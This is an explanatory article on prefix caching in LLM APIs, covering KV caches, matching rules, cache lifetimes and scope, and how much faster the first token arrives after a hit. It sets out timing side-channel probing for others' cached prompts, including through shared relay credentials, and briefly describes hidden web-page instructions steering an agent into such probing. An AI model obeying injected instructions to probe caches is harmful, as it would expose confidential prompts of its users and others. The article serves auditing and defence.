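# Observable signals of prefix cache hits in LLM APIs

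## What is a prefix cache hit, and who can share one?

A prefix cache stores the work a large language model (LLM) service has done on the beginnings of prompts. When a new prompt starts the same way as an earlier one, the service can reuse that work instead of repeating it. A request that reuses any stored work is a cache hit, and one that reuses none is a miss. Companies that sell access to models through an application programming interface (API) mostly call the feature "prompt caching" or "context caching".

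Clients can observe the effects of a cache hit, though not the cache itself. The first part of the answer usually arrives sooner, the response may show how much of the input came from the cache, and that part of the input usually costs less. OpenAI, for example, discounts cached input by up to 95%.

### What the service stores

Language models process text as tokens, short strings that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Serving a request takes two stages. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, many tokens at once, before it produces any output. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey by Li, Wang and Chen (2026), describes both stages in detail. For long prompts, prefill accounts for most of the wait for the first token, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a benchmark of LLM serving on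 Nvidia's H100 chips.

Both stages depend on attention, which lets the model use information from other tokens in the text when it processes a given token. In every attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. Loosely, a token's key determines how much it influences other tokens, and its value holds the information it contributes to them. The stored keys and values of a prompt are its KV cache.

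A server normally keeps a KV cache while it answers a request so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new output token. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache after the answer is complete and reuses it for later requests.

After a hit, the model still has to process the new part of the prompt, and it generates a fresh response because the cache contains no finished answers.

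### Why the match has to begin at the first token

Nearly all chat models are "decoder-only", which means that each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The keys and values of the 500th token therefore depend only on tokens 1 to 500. If two prompts share their first 500 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same in both, and the model can reuse stored copies without any change in its behaviour. Encoder models, which some services use to turn text into searchable vectors, can't do this because every token attends to every other, and a new last word changes the result for the first.

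*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a timing audit of 17 commercial APIs conducted in September and October 2024, illustrates the rule with short sentences. Suppose the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps".

- "The quick brown fox runs" can hit. It agrees with the stored prompt for four words, and only "runs" is new.
- "A quick brown fox jumps" misses. It also has four words in common with the stored prompt, but the difference comes first. By the time the model reaches "fox", the keys and values in its deeper layers have absorbed "A" where the stored ones absorbed "The".

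A changing timestamp in the first line of a prompt prevents everything after it from matching the cache, while a new question at the end requires prefill only for the question itself.

Services assemble the client's settings and messages into one long text and match on that, so the prompt may not start with what the client typed first. OpenAI puts its own hidden system message first, followed by the definitions of any tools the model may call, the developer's instructions and the conversation. Anthropic's order is tools, system instructions, then messages, according to its developer guide, *Prompt caching*. Renaming one tool therefore changes the prompt near its beginning, even if every message stays the same.

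In some recent models, the server may have to resume well before the place where the two prompts diverge. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), a blog post on the open-source serving engine SGLang, covers hybrid models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K3, which combine ordinary attention with other kinds of layer. A sliding-window layer needs only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. A recurrent layer keeps a running state, and the server can resume only at the exact token where it saved a copy of that state. The server therefore resumes from the furthest point that works for all the layers.

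### A lookup, step by step

Commercial providers publish only part of their matching procedure. Open-source engines publish all of it, and vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the design document of a widely used one, sets out these steps:

1. The server converts the prompt into tokens and cuts them into blocks of a fixed size, by default 16 tokens.
2. It computes a hash of the first block, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same tokens will produce.
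3. It computes the hash of the second block from that block's tokens together with the hash of the first block, and continues in this way to the last full block.
4. It looks up the hashes in order and stops at the first one that is not in the store.
5. It fetches the keys and values for the blocks that matched, runs prefill on the rest of the prompt, and adds each newly filled block to the store.

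Because each hash includes the one before it, a block's hash identifies the entire prompt up to the end of that block. In the fox example, if each word is one token and each block holds two tokens, the prompt that ends in "runs" matches on the blocks "The quick" and "brown fox". (Commercial services do not cache prompts this short.) The prompt that begins with "A" does not match on its first block, "A quick". Its second block is also "brown fox", but that block's hash includes the hash of "A quick", so it does not match either.

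vLLM stores full blocks only. In the document's own example, blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt of 14 tokens agrees with an earlier one for the first 10. Two blocks match, which makes 8 tokens. The third block agrees for two of its four tokens, and the server computes all of it again. In exact terms, then, a hit is a request that reuses at least one stored block.

SGLang achieves a similar result by storing prefixes in a tree that branches wherever two prompts diverge. It searches the tree for the longest stored prefix that matches the new prompt.

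### Automatic caching and marked breakpoints

Services differ in whether the client has to ask for caching. OpenAI caches by default on its supported models. Google does the same for Gemini 2.5 and newer models, and calls this implicit caching. Google Cloud also documents explicit caching, in which the client declares the content to store and then refers to it in later requests.

Anthropic caches nothing unless the request contains a `cache_control` field. The client can attach this field at up to four places in the prompt. Each place becomes a breakpoint, which marks the end of a prefix that the service will store. The client can also set the field once for the whole request, and the service then puts the breakpoint at the end of the last part it can cache. Anthropic calls this "automatic caching", which is a little misleading, since a client who omits the field will see only misses.

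Breakpoints matter for detection because a prompt can share a long opening with an earlier one and still miss the cache. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt with five unchanging parts followed by a sixth that contains a timestamp and the user's message. If the breakpoint is on the sixth part, the service stores a single entry, for the prefix that ends there. The next request has a different timestamp, so that entry does not match. The service then checks the earlier parts, going back at most 20 positions, and finds nothing because no request stored an entry that ended at one of them. The client pays to write to the cache every time and never reads from it. Moving the breakpoint to the fifth part lets later requests reuse the unchanging prefix.

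Fixed instructions can also miss the cache when the client sets no breakpoints. On OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, the default breakpoint falls at the end of the latest eligible message. If that message changes with each request, the fixed instructions before it may not be reused from the cache until the client adds its own breakpoint after them.

### How long an entry lasts

Keys and values take up a great deal of memory. A prompt of S tokens needs 2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes, where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel attention units) per layer, D the length of each key or value, and b the number of bytes per stored number. The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. Li and colleagues calculate 320 KiB per token for a model with about 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, vectors of length 128 and 2 bytes per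 number. At that rate, a prompt of 128K tokens takes up about 40 GiB, half the memory of an 80 GiB H100.

Servers therefore have to evict entries, and most start with the least recently used. When a request finishes, vLLM puts the blocks that no other request is using into a queue, with the end of the prompt ahead of its beginning. It takes blocks from the front of the queue when it needs room, and removes blocks from the queue when a new request hits them. SGLang's *Radix Cache Eviction Policies* describes a similar default, in which the server removes the tips of branches first and works towards the root, but keeps any prefix that a running request needs. Both schemes remove the end of a stored prompt first, so a later request may hit on the first half of a document and have to recompute the second. LMSYS describes how operators can delay this loss by moving entries to ordinary computer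 memory or external storage.

Customers of a commercial API cannot see how full the memory is, but they do get stated lifetimes:

- OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later: at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours if the client pays more for the write.
- OpenAI, earlier models: typically 5 to 10 minutes without use and at most an hour, or, with extended retention, typically about 30 minutes and at most 24 hours.
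- Anthropic: at least 5 minutes, or at least an hour at a higher write price.

Reading a cache entry can extend its lifetime. At Anthropic, each read of a 5-minute entry restarts the five minutes. Anthropic counts from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to arrive, about one minute remains for a follow-up. At OpenAI, a read guarantees another 30 minutes but does not restart a 12-hour period. These are minimum times, so a hit is still possible after they expire.

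A request can also miss before an entry expires. At Anthropic, an entry becomes available only once the first response has begun, so identical requests sent at the same moment may all miss. OpenAI keeps entries on individual machines, and a request can reuse an entry only if it reaches a machine that has it. OpenAI tries to route related requests to the same machine, but above about 15 requests per minute, some may overflow to others.

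### Who can share an entry

The cache scope is the set of requests that can share entries. Gu and colleagues distinguish three scopes: one cache per user, one per organisation (a group of users with a common billing account), and one global cache for all customers. Their audit found global sharing at seven providers. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a paper on hiding cache hits, reports that providers have since restricted sharing to an account, such as an organisation, workspace or project.

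OpenAI now states that it does not share caches between organisations or across its processing regions. Within an organisation, developers can narrow the scope further with the `prompt_cache_key` parameter. OpenAI caches requests with different keys separately, even if their prompts are identical.

Anthropic never shares a cache between organisations, but whether workspaces within an organisation share one depends on where the customer buys access. Workspaces have separate caches on Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock separate caches only by organisation, so two teams with separate workspaces might hit each other's entries there.

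All these rules apply to the account that the provider sees, which may not be the customer's. Relays resell access to many models, often forwarding all their customers' requests under one set of credentials. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source relay programs in front of OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default, and with a shared credential, all five let one customer read cache entries that another had created. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, the team found that one account could read another's cache entries for 12 of the 28 model labels tested.

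Better configuration would not always help, because Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. A relay with more than 100 customers cannot give each one its own workspace within a single organisation.

### Who has reason to detect hits

Paying customers have the most ordinary reason to check for cache hits, because a caching mistake produces no error message and only makes the service slower and more expensive. Some causes are hard to spot. Anthropic warns that certain programming languages shuffle the order of fields when they write out a tool call, which is enough to break the match. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of such mistakes in LLM agents, used a code-checking tool to search 571 agent applications and found 32 defects that nobody had reported. The applications' maintainers confirmed 21 of them and fixed 18.

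Customers may also want to check the provider. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token Inflation* that per-token bills are hard to audit because providers hide the model, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the execution, so auditors have little except the provider's own reports. A count of cached tokens is also such a report, but clients can measure response times themselves as a separate signal.

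Auditors want to know whether cache isolation works as documented. If one account sends a long random text and an unrelated account then gets a cache hit when it sends the same text, the two accounts share a cache.

Attackers can run the same test on text they suspect somebody else has sent. OpenAI calls this cache-hit probing. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a side channel between customers of one system, meaning that information leaks through timing rather than content. A hit can confirm that a confidential system prompt is in use, but it doesn't reveal which account sent it.

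Attackers still have a motive to probe a prefix cache that is isolated by account. Sun and Xiao point to software agents, which send requests that no person reviews. Hidden instructions in a web page could make an agent probe for other prompts sent under the same account, and anyone who steals an API key could probe for them directly.

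## How much sooner does the first token arrive after a hit?

The time to first token (TTFT) is the time between a client sending a request and receiving the first output token. On an idle server with a small model, a hit on about 2,000 tokens shortens the TTFT by roughly 40 to 120 ms. A hit on 100,000 tokens can save seconds at a commercial service, while a hit on a few dozen tokens usually saves too little for a client to measure.

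### Which part of the wait a hit shortens

A server runs prefill in steps. In each step, it takes pieces of the waiting prompts, in order of arrival, until it reaches a fixed number of tokens called the token budget. Sun and Xiao set this budget at 2,048 tokens on their test servers, so a prompt of 5,000 tokens took at least three steps. They divide the TTFT into three periods:

- Gateway time is what the request and its answer spend on the network and in the service's front end, which picks a machine for the request.
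- Queueing time is the wait on that machine. The current step has to end, and further steps may come before the request's turn.
- Execution time covers the steps that process the prompt itself, up to and including the one that produces the first token.

A hit shortens execution time because the machine has fewer tokens to process. It does not change network time or the queue on a given machine, although the service may send the request to a different machine because that one has the prefix. On a busy service, queueing times can vary by more than a hit saves.

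In lab tests without competing requests, execution time is nearly all of the TTFT. *PrefixBench-H100* sent requests one at a time and reported no measurable queueing in vLLM's counters and only 2 to 3 ms of connection time. With reuse switched off, it still measured 345 ms for a request with a shared prefix of 8,192 tokens.

### How the saving depends on the length of the prefix

Suppose that a prompt has n tokens and that the first k of them are in the cache. After a miss, the server computes the keys and values for all n tokens. After a hit, it loads the KV cache of the first k and computes only the other n − k. Those remaining tokens take the same work in both cases, because they attend to the same earlier tokens. They cancel out, which leaves:

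saving = time to compute the first k tokens − time to load their KV cache

Sun and Xiao's formula for the length of a step makes it possible to say more about the computing time. For a step that processes q tokens of a single prompt, starting after the first s tokens, it reads:

step time = f + w × q + c × q × (s + q/2)

Here f is the fixed time it takes to run a step, w is the time it takes to pass one token through the model's weights, and c is the time it takes to attend to one earlier token. The tokens in this piece have on average about s + q/2 tokens before them, which explains the last factor. Sun and Xiao fitted the formula to 65,876 steps on two Nvidia L40S graphics processors (GPUs). Its errors had a standard deviation of 3.34 ms.

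Adding up the steps for the first k tokens gives w × k + c × k²/2, plus f for every step that the hit avoids entirely. Ignoring f and the loading time, each cached token saves w + c × k/2 on average. The time w is the same for every token, but the average attention time grows with the prefix because later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to. A hit on 10,000 tokens should therefore save somewhat more than ten times as much time as a hit on 1,000.

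*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on timing attacks, uses a simpler formula, in which prefill time is proportional to (n − k) × n. This works for estimating k when the prompt length is known, which was the paper's purpose. It is less suitable for estimating how time grows with length, because it includes attention but leaves out the term w. In *PrefixBench-H100*, a shared prefix four times as long made the TTFT without reuse about 3.7 times as long on vLLM. The simpler formula would give an increase of more than ten times, because it omits the work that is the same for every token, which still takes up most of the prefill time at these lengths.

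The derivation also shows why percentage reductions in TTFT can mislead. The milliseconds saved depend on the cached tokens and hardly at all on the tokens after them. A hit on 2,000 tokens saves about as much time when 100 new tokens follow as when 10,000 do, but that saving is a much smaller share of the TTFT for the longer prompt.

Loading cached tokens usually takes much less time than computing them. *LLMServingSim2.0* (2025), a simulator of LLM servers, models each hit as memory transfers of the cached blocks. It keeps blocks in the GPU's memory first and moves evicted ones to the host computer's memory. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, needs 128 KiB of KV cache per token, so 8,192 tokens take up 1 GiB. By a rough calculation, the memory of the H100 used in *PrefixBench-H100* can deliver that in about 0.3 ms, while loading it from the host's memory over an assumed link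 of 50 GB per second takes about 21 ms. Computing the same tokens takes hundreds of milliseconds on an L40S.

### What 16, 128, 1,024 and 8,192 cached tokens save

Sun and Xiao measured 334.4 ms for a step of 4,096 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B on one L40S, an average of 0.082 ms per token. The time jumps by a median of 6.01 ms every 128 tokens rather than rising evenly with each token. A likely reason is that GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size, and a partly filled tile takes about as long as a full one.

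We can use these figures to estimate the saving, before accounting for loading time, either by counting only the jumps or by multiplying the number of cached tokens by the average time per token.

| Cached tokens | Boundaries crossed | Saving from jumps alone | Saving at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none in 7 of 8 cases, otherwise 1 | 0 or 6 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 128 | 1 | 6 ms | 10 ms |
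| 1,024 | 8 | 48 ms | 84 ms |
| 8,192 | 64 | 385 ms | 669 ms |

Counting jumps probably underestimates the time saved, because it ignores any rise between the boundaries and any jumps larger than the median. The average rate overestimates the saving for short prefixes, because it includes a share of the step's fixed overhead, which a hit avoids only if it removes a whole step. For 8,192 tokens, which would fill two such steps, the average rate is the better estimate. The true saving may be higher, since tokens in the second step have more earlier tokens to attend to.

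A larger model on faster hardware, Qwen3-32B spread over two A100 GPUs, gave a staircase of the same width. A step of 4,096 tokens took 614.7 ms, and the median jump was 9.64 ms. The same two methods give an estimated saving of 77 to 154 ms for 1,024 cached tokens.

The staircase also explains why one more cached token usually saves no measurable time. vLLM reuses only full blocks, which hold 16 tokens by default, so one more matching token leaves the server's work unchanged in 15 of 16 cases. When the token completes a block, the 16 tokens saved cross a 128-token boundary in only one of eight cases. Only about one extra token in 128 therefore saves 6 ms.

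Even that jump is hard to see. When Sun and Xiao's server repeated a step of the same shape, the middle half of the durations typically spanned 1.2% to 1.4% of the step time, or 4 to 5 ms for a step of 4,096 tokens. Over the internet, the variation is much larger. On Anthropic's API, the time to first token had a standard deviation of 100 to 190 ms across short requests sent within milliseconds of each other.

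### Gaps measured on local servers

Direct comparisons of hits and misses exist for several models and machines. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) tested vLLM on an A100 with 50 hits and 50 misses, and confirmed from the server's counters that the misses were almost entirely uncached. *PrefixBench-H100* compares vLLM with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, and gives medians over 40 requests with reuse on or off. The ratio in the table below is the TTFT after a hit divided by the TTFT after a miss.

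| Source and engine | Model and hardware | Shared tokens | Miss | Hit | Ratio | Saving per shared token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addagada, vLLM | Qwen2.5-7B, A100 | 1,447 | 104.1 ms | 38.7 ms | 0.37 | 0.045 ms |
| Addagada, vLLM | Qwen2.5-7B, A100 | 2,119 | 149.6 ms | 32.8 ms | 0.22 | 0.055 ms |
| *PrefixBench-H100*, vLLM | Qwen2-7B, H100 NVL | 2,048 | 92.1 ms | 37.2 ms | 0.40 | 0.027 ms |
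| *PrefixBench-H100*, vLLM | Qwen2-7B, H100 NVL | 8,192 | 345.1 ms | 53.0 ms | 0.15 | 0.036 ms |
| *PrefixBench-H100*, TensorRT-LLM | Qwen2-7B, H100 NVL | 2,048 | 90.5 ms | 48.4 ms | 0.53 | 0.021 ms |
| *PrefixBench-H100*, TensorRT-LLM | Qwen2-7B, H100 NVL | 8,192 | 306.1 ms | 58.2 ms | 0.19 | 0.030 ms |
| Addagada, llama.cpp | Qwen2.5-3B, Apple M4 | 781 | 1,861 ms | 173 ms | 0.09 | 2.2 ms |

In each pair of rows with the same model and engine, the longer prefix saves more time per token, as the derivation predicts. The hardware also matters, since in the last row a hit on 781 tokens saves more time on an M4, a consumer chip, than a hit on 8,192 tokens saves on an H100, even though the M4 runs a smaller model.

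*PrefixBench-H100* also reports that with no shared prefix, switching reuse on changed the median TTFT by at most 0.2 ms, so searching the cache adds almost no delay. Three repeats of the vLLM test with 8,192 shared tokens gave medians of 54.0, 53.8 and 54.0 ms, so a gap of almost 300 ms is easy to detect in these conditions.

Addagada attributes the weaker signal at 1,447 tokens to the smaller amount of computation that a hit avoids. That is only part of the reason, because hits were also slower at 1,447 tokens than at 2,119 (38.7 ms against 32.8 ms), and a shorter prefix should not slow them down. If hits had taken 32.8 ms in both tests, Addagada's ratio at 1,447 tokens would have been 0.32.

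Earlier measurements by Zheng and colleagues show a similar pattern. In 2024, they ran vLLM on their own machines with Llama-2 70B and timed 100 experiments. The times for hits and misses did not overlap, and the gap between them grew with the length of the cached prefix. The gap remained when they changed the model (from 8 to 70 billion parameters), the type and number of GPUs, and the settings that control the randomness of the output.

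They found it harder to tell how much of a prompt was in the cache. With prompts of 800 tokens and blocks of 16, the timings for neighbouring numbers of cached blocks often overlapped. A classifier trained on 600 timings still found the exact number of blocks in 86% of cases, and in 87% for prompts of 1,600 tokens. Sun and Xiao's timings on the L40S would hardly allow such precision, since they are almost the same for most neighbouring block counts. The 2024 result comes from a much larger model on eight GPUs, with no public network between client and server, and may not apply to other systems.

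### Gaps at commercial services

One early set of figures comes from a provider's own launch announcement. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) gives three examples:

- For questions about a book, with 100,000 cached tokens, the TTFT fell from 11.5 s to 2.4 s.
- For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with many worked examples, it fell from 1.6 s to 1.1 s.
- For a conversation of ten turns with a long system prompt, it fell from about 10 s to about 2.5 s.

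The saving is 0.091 ms per token for the book example and 0.05 ms per token for the 10,000-token prompt, which again fits the saving per token growing with prompt length. However, Anthropic did not publish the number of requests or the spread of the timings, and the models of that time have long been replaced.

Later tests on agents found smaller reductions. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt, in 40 sessions per model and caching strategy. In the comparison group, they put a random identifier at the start of the prompt so that nothing could match. With the best strategy for each model, caching reduced the TTFT by 31% for GPT-4o, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reductions are well below those in the laboratory, partly because the TTFT also includes network time,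 queueing and the time to process uncached search results. With a 50,000-token prompt, the TTFT of GPT-4o fell by 60%, from 4,290 to 1,699 ms.

In the same study, three of the four models were 10% to 18% slower with caching "on" than in the comparison group when prompts were 500 tokens long, which is too short for any of the services to cache. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to server variation. They report that the reductions in the main experiment were statistically significant and that its timings varied less, but a single reduction of 6% or 13% at a commercial service is still weak evidence of a hit.

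For current models, the most useful figures come from Sun and Xiao, who compared the TTFT of long prompts of fresh random text with that of 64-token prompts. None of the long prompts could hit the cache, so their extra TTFT is the time taken to process them in full. A hit on the whole prompt could save roughly this much, minus the time to load the cache.

| Service and model | 16,384 tokens | 98,304 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
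|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 338 ms | 1,441 ms | 1,405 to 2,543 ms |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 ms | 381 ms | not tested |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 95 ms | 759 ms | not tested |

At OpenAI and Google, the time a hit saves per token rises with prompt length. At Anthropic, three runs with 131,072 tokens varied too much to show such a trend. The time saved per token also differs widely between services. At the rate measured for 16,384 tokens on GPT-5.6 Luna, a hit on 1,024 tokens would save about 2.5 ms, which is far too little to see in a single response over the internet.

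### How to measure the time to first token

Most experimenters use streaming, in which the service sends each piece of the answer as soon as it is ready. The client starts a clock when it sends the request and stops it when the first piece arrives. Lumer and colleagues stopped the clock at the first chunk of the response, whereas *PrefixBench-H100* used the first non-empty token. Waiting for a non-empty token is safer, because a stream can open with a message that contains no text. If the service sends that message before prefill is complete, its arrival time doesn't indicate whether there was a hit.

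Another method is to limit the output to one token and time the whole response, which is complete at the end of prefill, when the model produces its first token. This works without streaming and costs less. It should not distort the result, because the median TTFT in *PrefixBench-H100* changed by at most 1.2 ms when the output length rose from 32 to 512 tokens.

Some services may refuse a limit of one token or enforce a higher minimum. Sun and Xiao asked for one token at Anthropic and allowed up to 16 at OpenAI and Google. They streamed the responses, so the extra tokens did not affect the TTFT. Without streaming, the extra tokens would have added to the measured time. At the speed vLLM reached for single requests in *PrefixBench-H100*, about 129 tokens per second, 15 extra tokens take about 116 ms, twice the time that a hit on 2,048 tokens saved on the same machine. A constant delay would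 do little harm, but the delay can vary between requests because some answers end before the limit.

Hidden reasoning causes a bigger problem. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some services hide it from the client. The first visible token arrives only after the reasoning is complete. At 129 tokens per second, 400 hidden tokens take 3.1 s and 500 take 3.9 s. This 0.8 s difference is unrelated to the cache and would hide all but the largest savings. Limiting the output to one token may not help. If hidden tokens count towards the limit, the response may come back empty, although its total time can still be useful. If they do not count, the measured time includes all the reasoning.

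Where possible, the experimenter should switch reasoning off, or stop timing at the first sign of reasoning if the service reports one. The reasoning setting must stay the same for every request. OpenAI warns that changing the reasoning effort can rewrite the hidden system instructions at the start of the prompt, so a different setting could by itself make a probe miss the cache.

OpenAI also offers "prewarm" requests for GPT-5.6 and later models, which fill the cache without producing any output. They can serve as priming requests but not as probes, because they return no first token to time.

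Where the TTFT is measured also matters. Addagada read it from vLLM's internal counters, which exclude network delay, but only the operator of a server can do this. An ordinary client's measurement includes network delay. A steady delay cancels out when the client compares hits with misses, provided that it sends both from the same place and in the same way. A probe on a new encrypted connection may look like a miss next to one on a connection that was already open, because opening a connection takes additional trips between client and server.

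## Why do some hits arrive no sooner than misses?

Network and queueing delays vary from request to request and can hide the time a hit saves. Other delays affect only hits and can make them slower than misses.

The timing signal can vanish even when the cache works. For *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) timed 250 intended hits and 250 misses on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in late 2025, using 4,096-token prompts. More than half of the intended hits reported the expected cached tokens, yet mean TTFT was 784 ms for intended hits and 825 ms for misses. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative curves, gave p = 0.13, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 13% of tests. A year earlier, Gu and colleagues had found a clear difference for the same model, with p around 10⁻²⁶. At Groq, another provider in Fahey's study, hits were slower than misses.

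| Cause | Effect on the timings |
|---|---|
| Network path | Shifts both groups and adds spread |
| Queueing and batching | Shifts both groups and adds spread |
| Busy machine holds the prefix | Delays hits only, and can reverse the gap |
| Slow storage | Delays hits only, and can cancel or reverse the gap |
| Request goes to a machine without the entry | Turns an intended hit into a miss, which shrinks the gap |

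### The network path

Varying network delay spreads out the response times of both hits and misses, so some hits can arrive no sooner than misses. It can also produce a false gap if the experimenter measures hits at one time of day and misses at another. A steady delay adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Averages can mislead when timings vary this much. In one of Fahey's tests, two accounts sent requests to OpenAI through the relay OpenRouter, each with its own OpenAI key. The responses showed no cache sharing, yet the supposed hits were 310 ms faster on average than the misses (1.27 s against 1.58 s). The two sets of timings did not differ significantly in the KS test (p = 0.16).

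The network is often not the main source of the variation in response times. When Sun and Xiao sent their bursts of short requests to Anthropic's API, the requests met much the same network conditions, but the answers came back in nearly random order, so most of the spread in their timings seems to come from inside the service.

### Queueing and batching

On any one machine, hits and misses wait behind the same kinds of requests. An uncached prompt of 16,384 tokens takes at least eight steps of 2,048 tokens to process. At the speed Sun and Xiao measured on an L40S, that is about 1.3 s, twice the time saved by a hit on 8,192 tokens. A hit queued behind such a prompt can therefore arrive later than a miss that doesn't have to wait.

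Batching also makes the time saved by a hit irregular. Suppose a machine is busy enough to fill every step with 2,048 tokens from several prompts. A hit on 900 tokens frees 900 token slots in a step, but the scheduler gives them to other waiting prompts, so the step takes about as long as before. The first token comes sooner only if the hit lets the machine finish processing the prompt at least one step earlier.

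If the prompt is equally likely to start at any place in a step, a hit saves a full step, about 167 ms on the L40S, in 900 of 2,048 cases, or 44%. In the other 56%, it arrives no sooner than a miss would have. The average saving is still about the same as on an idle server, at 73 ms.

### How far hits and misses overlap

Pennas and colleagues measured how these conditions combine on their own vLLM servers. They describe each comparison by the overlap between the two distributions of TTFT:

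overlap = ∫ min(h(t), m(t)) dt

Here h(t) and m(t) are the probability densities of TTFT for hits and misses. Pennas and colleagues estimated them with kernel density estimation, which turns a limited sample into a smooth curve. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and an overlap of 0 means no timing could come from both.

If hits and misses are equally likely, the best guess from a single timing is correct with probability 1 − overlap/2. Sun and Xiao use a related measure, the single-probe advantage. An advantage of *a* means the guess is correct with probability (1 + *a*)/2, so the largest possible advantage is 1 − overlap.

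As an illustration, suppose that both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation and that a hit saves 50 ms on average:

| Standard deviation | Overlap | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.01 | 99% |
| 50 ms | 0.62 | 69% |
| 150 ms | 0.87 | 57% |

Hit and miss latencies overlap more when the time a hit saves is small relative to the variation in latency. A busy server can therefore make hits hard to recognise by increasing that variation, even if the average time saved stays the same.

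Pennas and colleagues ran most of their models on one A100 GPU, and split Llama3-70B across two of the faster H100s. They varied four conditions:

- **Prefix length.** At one request per second, the overlap fell as the shared prefix grew, especially for the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model needed a certain prefix length before the gap became noticeable.
- **Model size.** For a given prefix length, larger models had wider gaps, and their gaps became visible at shorter lengths. For LLaVA-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, hits and misses took almost the same time.
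- **Request rate.** The overlap rose with the number of requests per second. At high rates, hits and misses were nearly indistinguishable for every model on either type of GPU.
- **GPU.** Llama2-7B had a smaller gap on an H100 than on an A100, because the H100 processed the misses much faster. The difference in overlap was clearest for short prompts.

In a separate ten-minute run with Llama2-13B, a simulated attacker reconstructed private text only while the overlap was below about 60%. A single guess is correct at most 70% of the time at 60% overlap, by the formula above.

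The detailed timings under load used prefixes of at most 500 tokens, for which a hit saves little time. Sun and Xiao tested longer prefixes on two machines, each with about 6 to 19 requests in progress. The upper bound on the single-probe advantage was 0.093 for hits on 2,048 tokens and 0.249 for hits on 7,168 tokens. Even at 7,168 tokens, where a hit saves more than half a second of computing, at most 62% of guesses would be correct. Correcting each timing for the load at that moment made these hits easier to detect.

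### Does a larger model make hits easier to see?

Gu and colleagues found no such pattern at Fireworks, a commercial provider of open-weight models. They tested the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models there and detected caching at every size. They scored each model by average precision, which measures how well the timings rank intended hits ahead of misses. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 when the groups are equal in size. The score had no clear relation to model size.

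Queueing could explain the disagreement. A larger model takes longer on every step, including the steps that other requests run while a probe waits. Suppose that a hit saves 50 ms, that the standard deviation of latency is also 50 ms, and that a larger model doubles the length of each step. Network noise would stay at 50 ms while the saving doubled, so the overlap between the hit and miss distributions would fall from 0.62 to 0.32. If the noise came from queueing instead, it would double along with the saving, and the overlap would stay at 0.62.

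Sun and Xiao's measurements on busy servers fit this account. A step of 4,096 tokens took almost twice as long with Qwen3-32B on pairs of A100s as with Llama-3.1-8B on an L40S, yet the upper bounds on the advantage for 7,168-token hits were close, at 0.276 and 0.249.

Hardware may also have evened out the results on Fireworks. A provider can run its larger models on more or faster GPUs, and customers cannot see which GPUs it uses. Pennas and colleagues found that a faster GPU narrows the gap between hits and misses for a given model.

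In the audit by Gu and colleagues, average precision was already fairly high and stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens, so a larger model had less room to improve it. A larger model also cannot correct errors that occur when a request meant to hit the cache goes to a machine without the cached prefix.

### A busy machine that holds the prefix

When a service runs a model on several machines, a cache-aware router chooses one based on each machine's load and how much of the prompt that machine has cached. The router may therefore send a hit to a busy machine when a miss would have gone to an idle one.

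Suppose the machine with the cached prefix has three full steps of work ahead of the probe, which take about 500 ms on an L40S, and the hit saves one step, or 167 ms. An idle machine without the prefix would have produced the first token about 330 ms sooner.

Sun and Xiao studied hits that ran on a different machine from the one a miss would have used, and predicted when the miss would have been ready. Across six runs, 9% to 38% of these hits were ready later than the predicted miss. Such hits are also more common in larger clusters. In the security tests, they accounted for about a third of all cached tokens on two machines, 61% on four and 78% on eight.

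In another experiment, Sun and Xiao separated the effect of routing from the computing time saved by a hit. They held back the first token of each hit until a miss on the same machine would have been ready. They then sent probes just as an idle second machine became available, so a miss could go there while a hit stayed on the loaded machine. Single timings still separated hits from misses with an advantage of 0.39. For probes sent 0.2 s earlier, when only the loaded machine could take them, the advantage was 0.06.

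For a client, an unusually late first token is therefore weak evidence of a miss. It may even be evidence of a hit if the experimenter knows that other machines were idle, but an ordinary API customer doesn't know this.

### Slow storage and the missing signal at DeepSeek

Loading a KV cache from outside GPU memory delays only hits. For Llama-3.1-8B on an L40S, each token has 128 KiB of KV cache and takes about 0.082 ms to compute, so storage has to deliver at least 1.6 GB per second for a hit to save any time. On a GPU four times as fast, the minimum is 6.4 GB per second.

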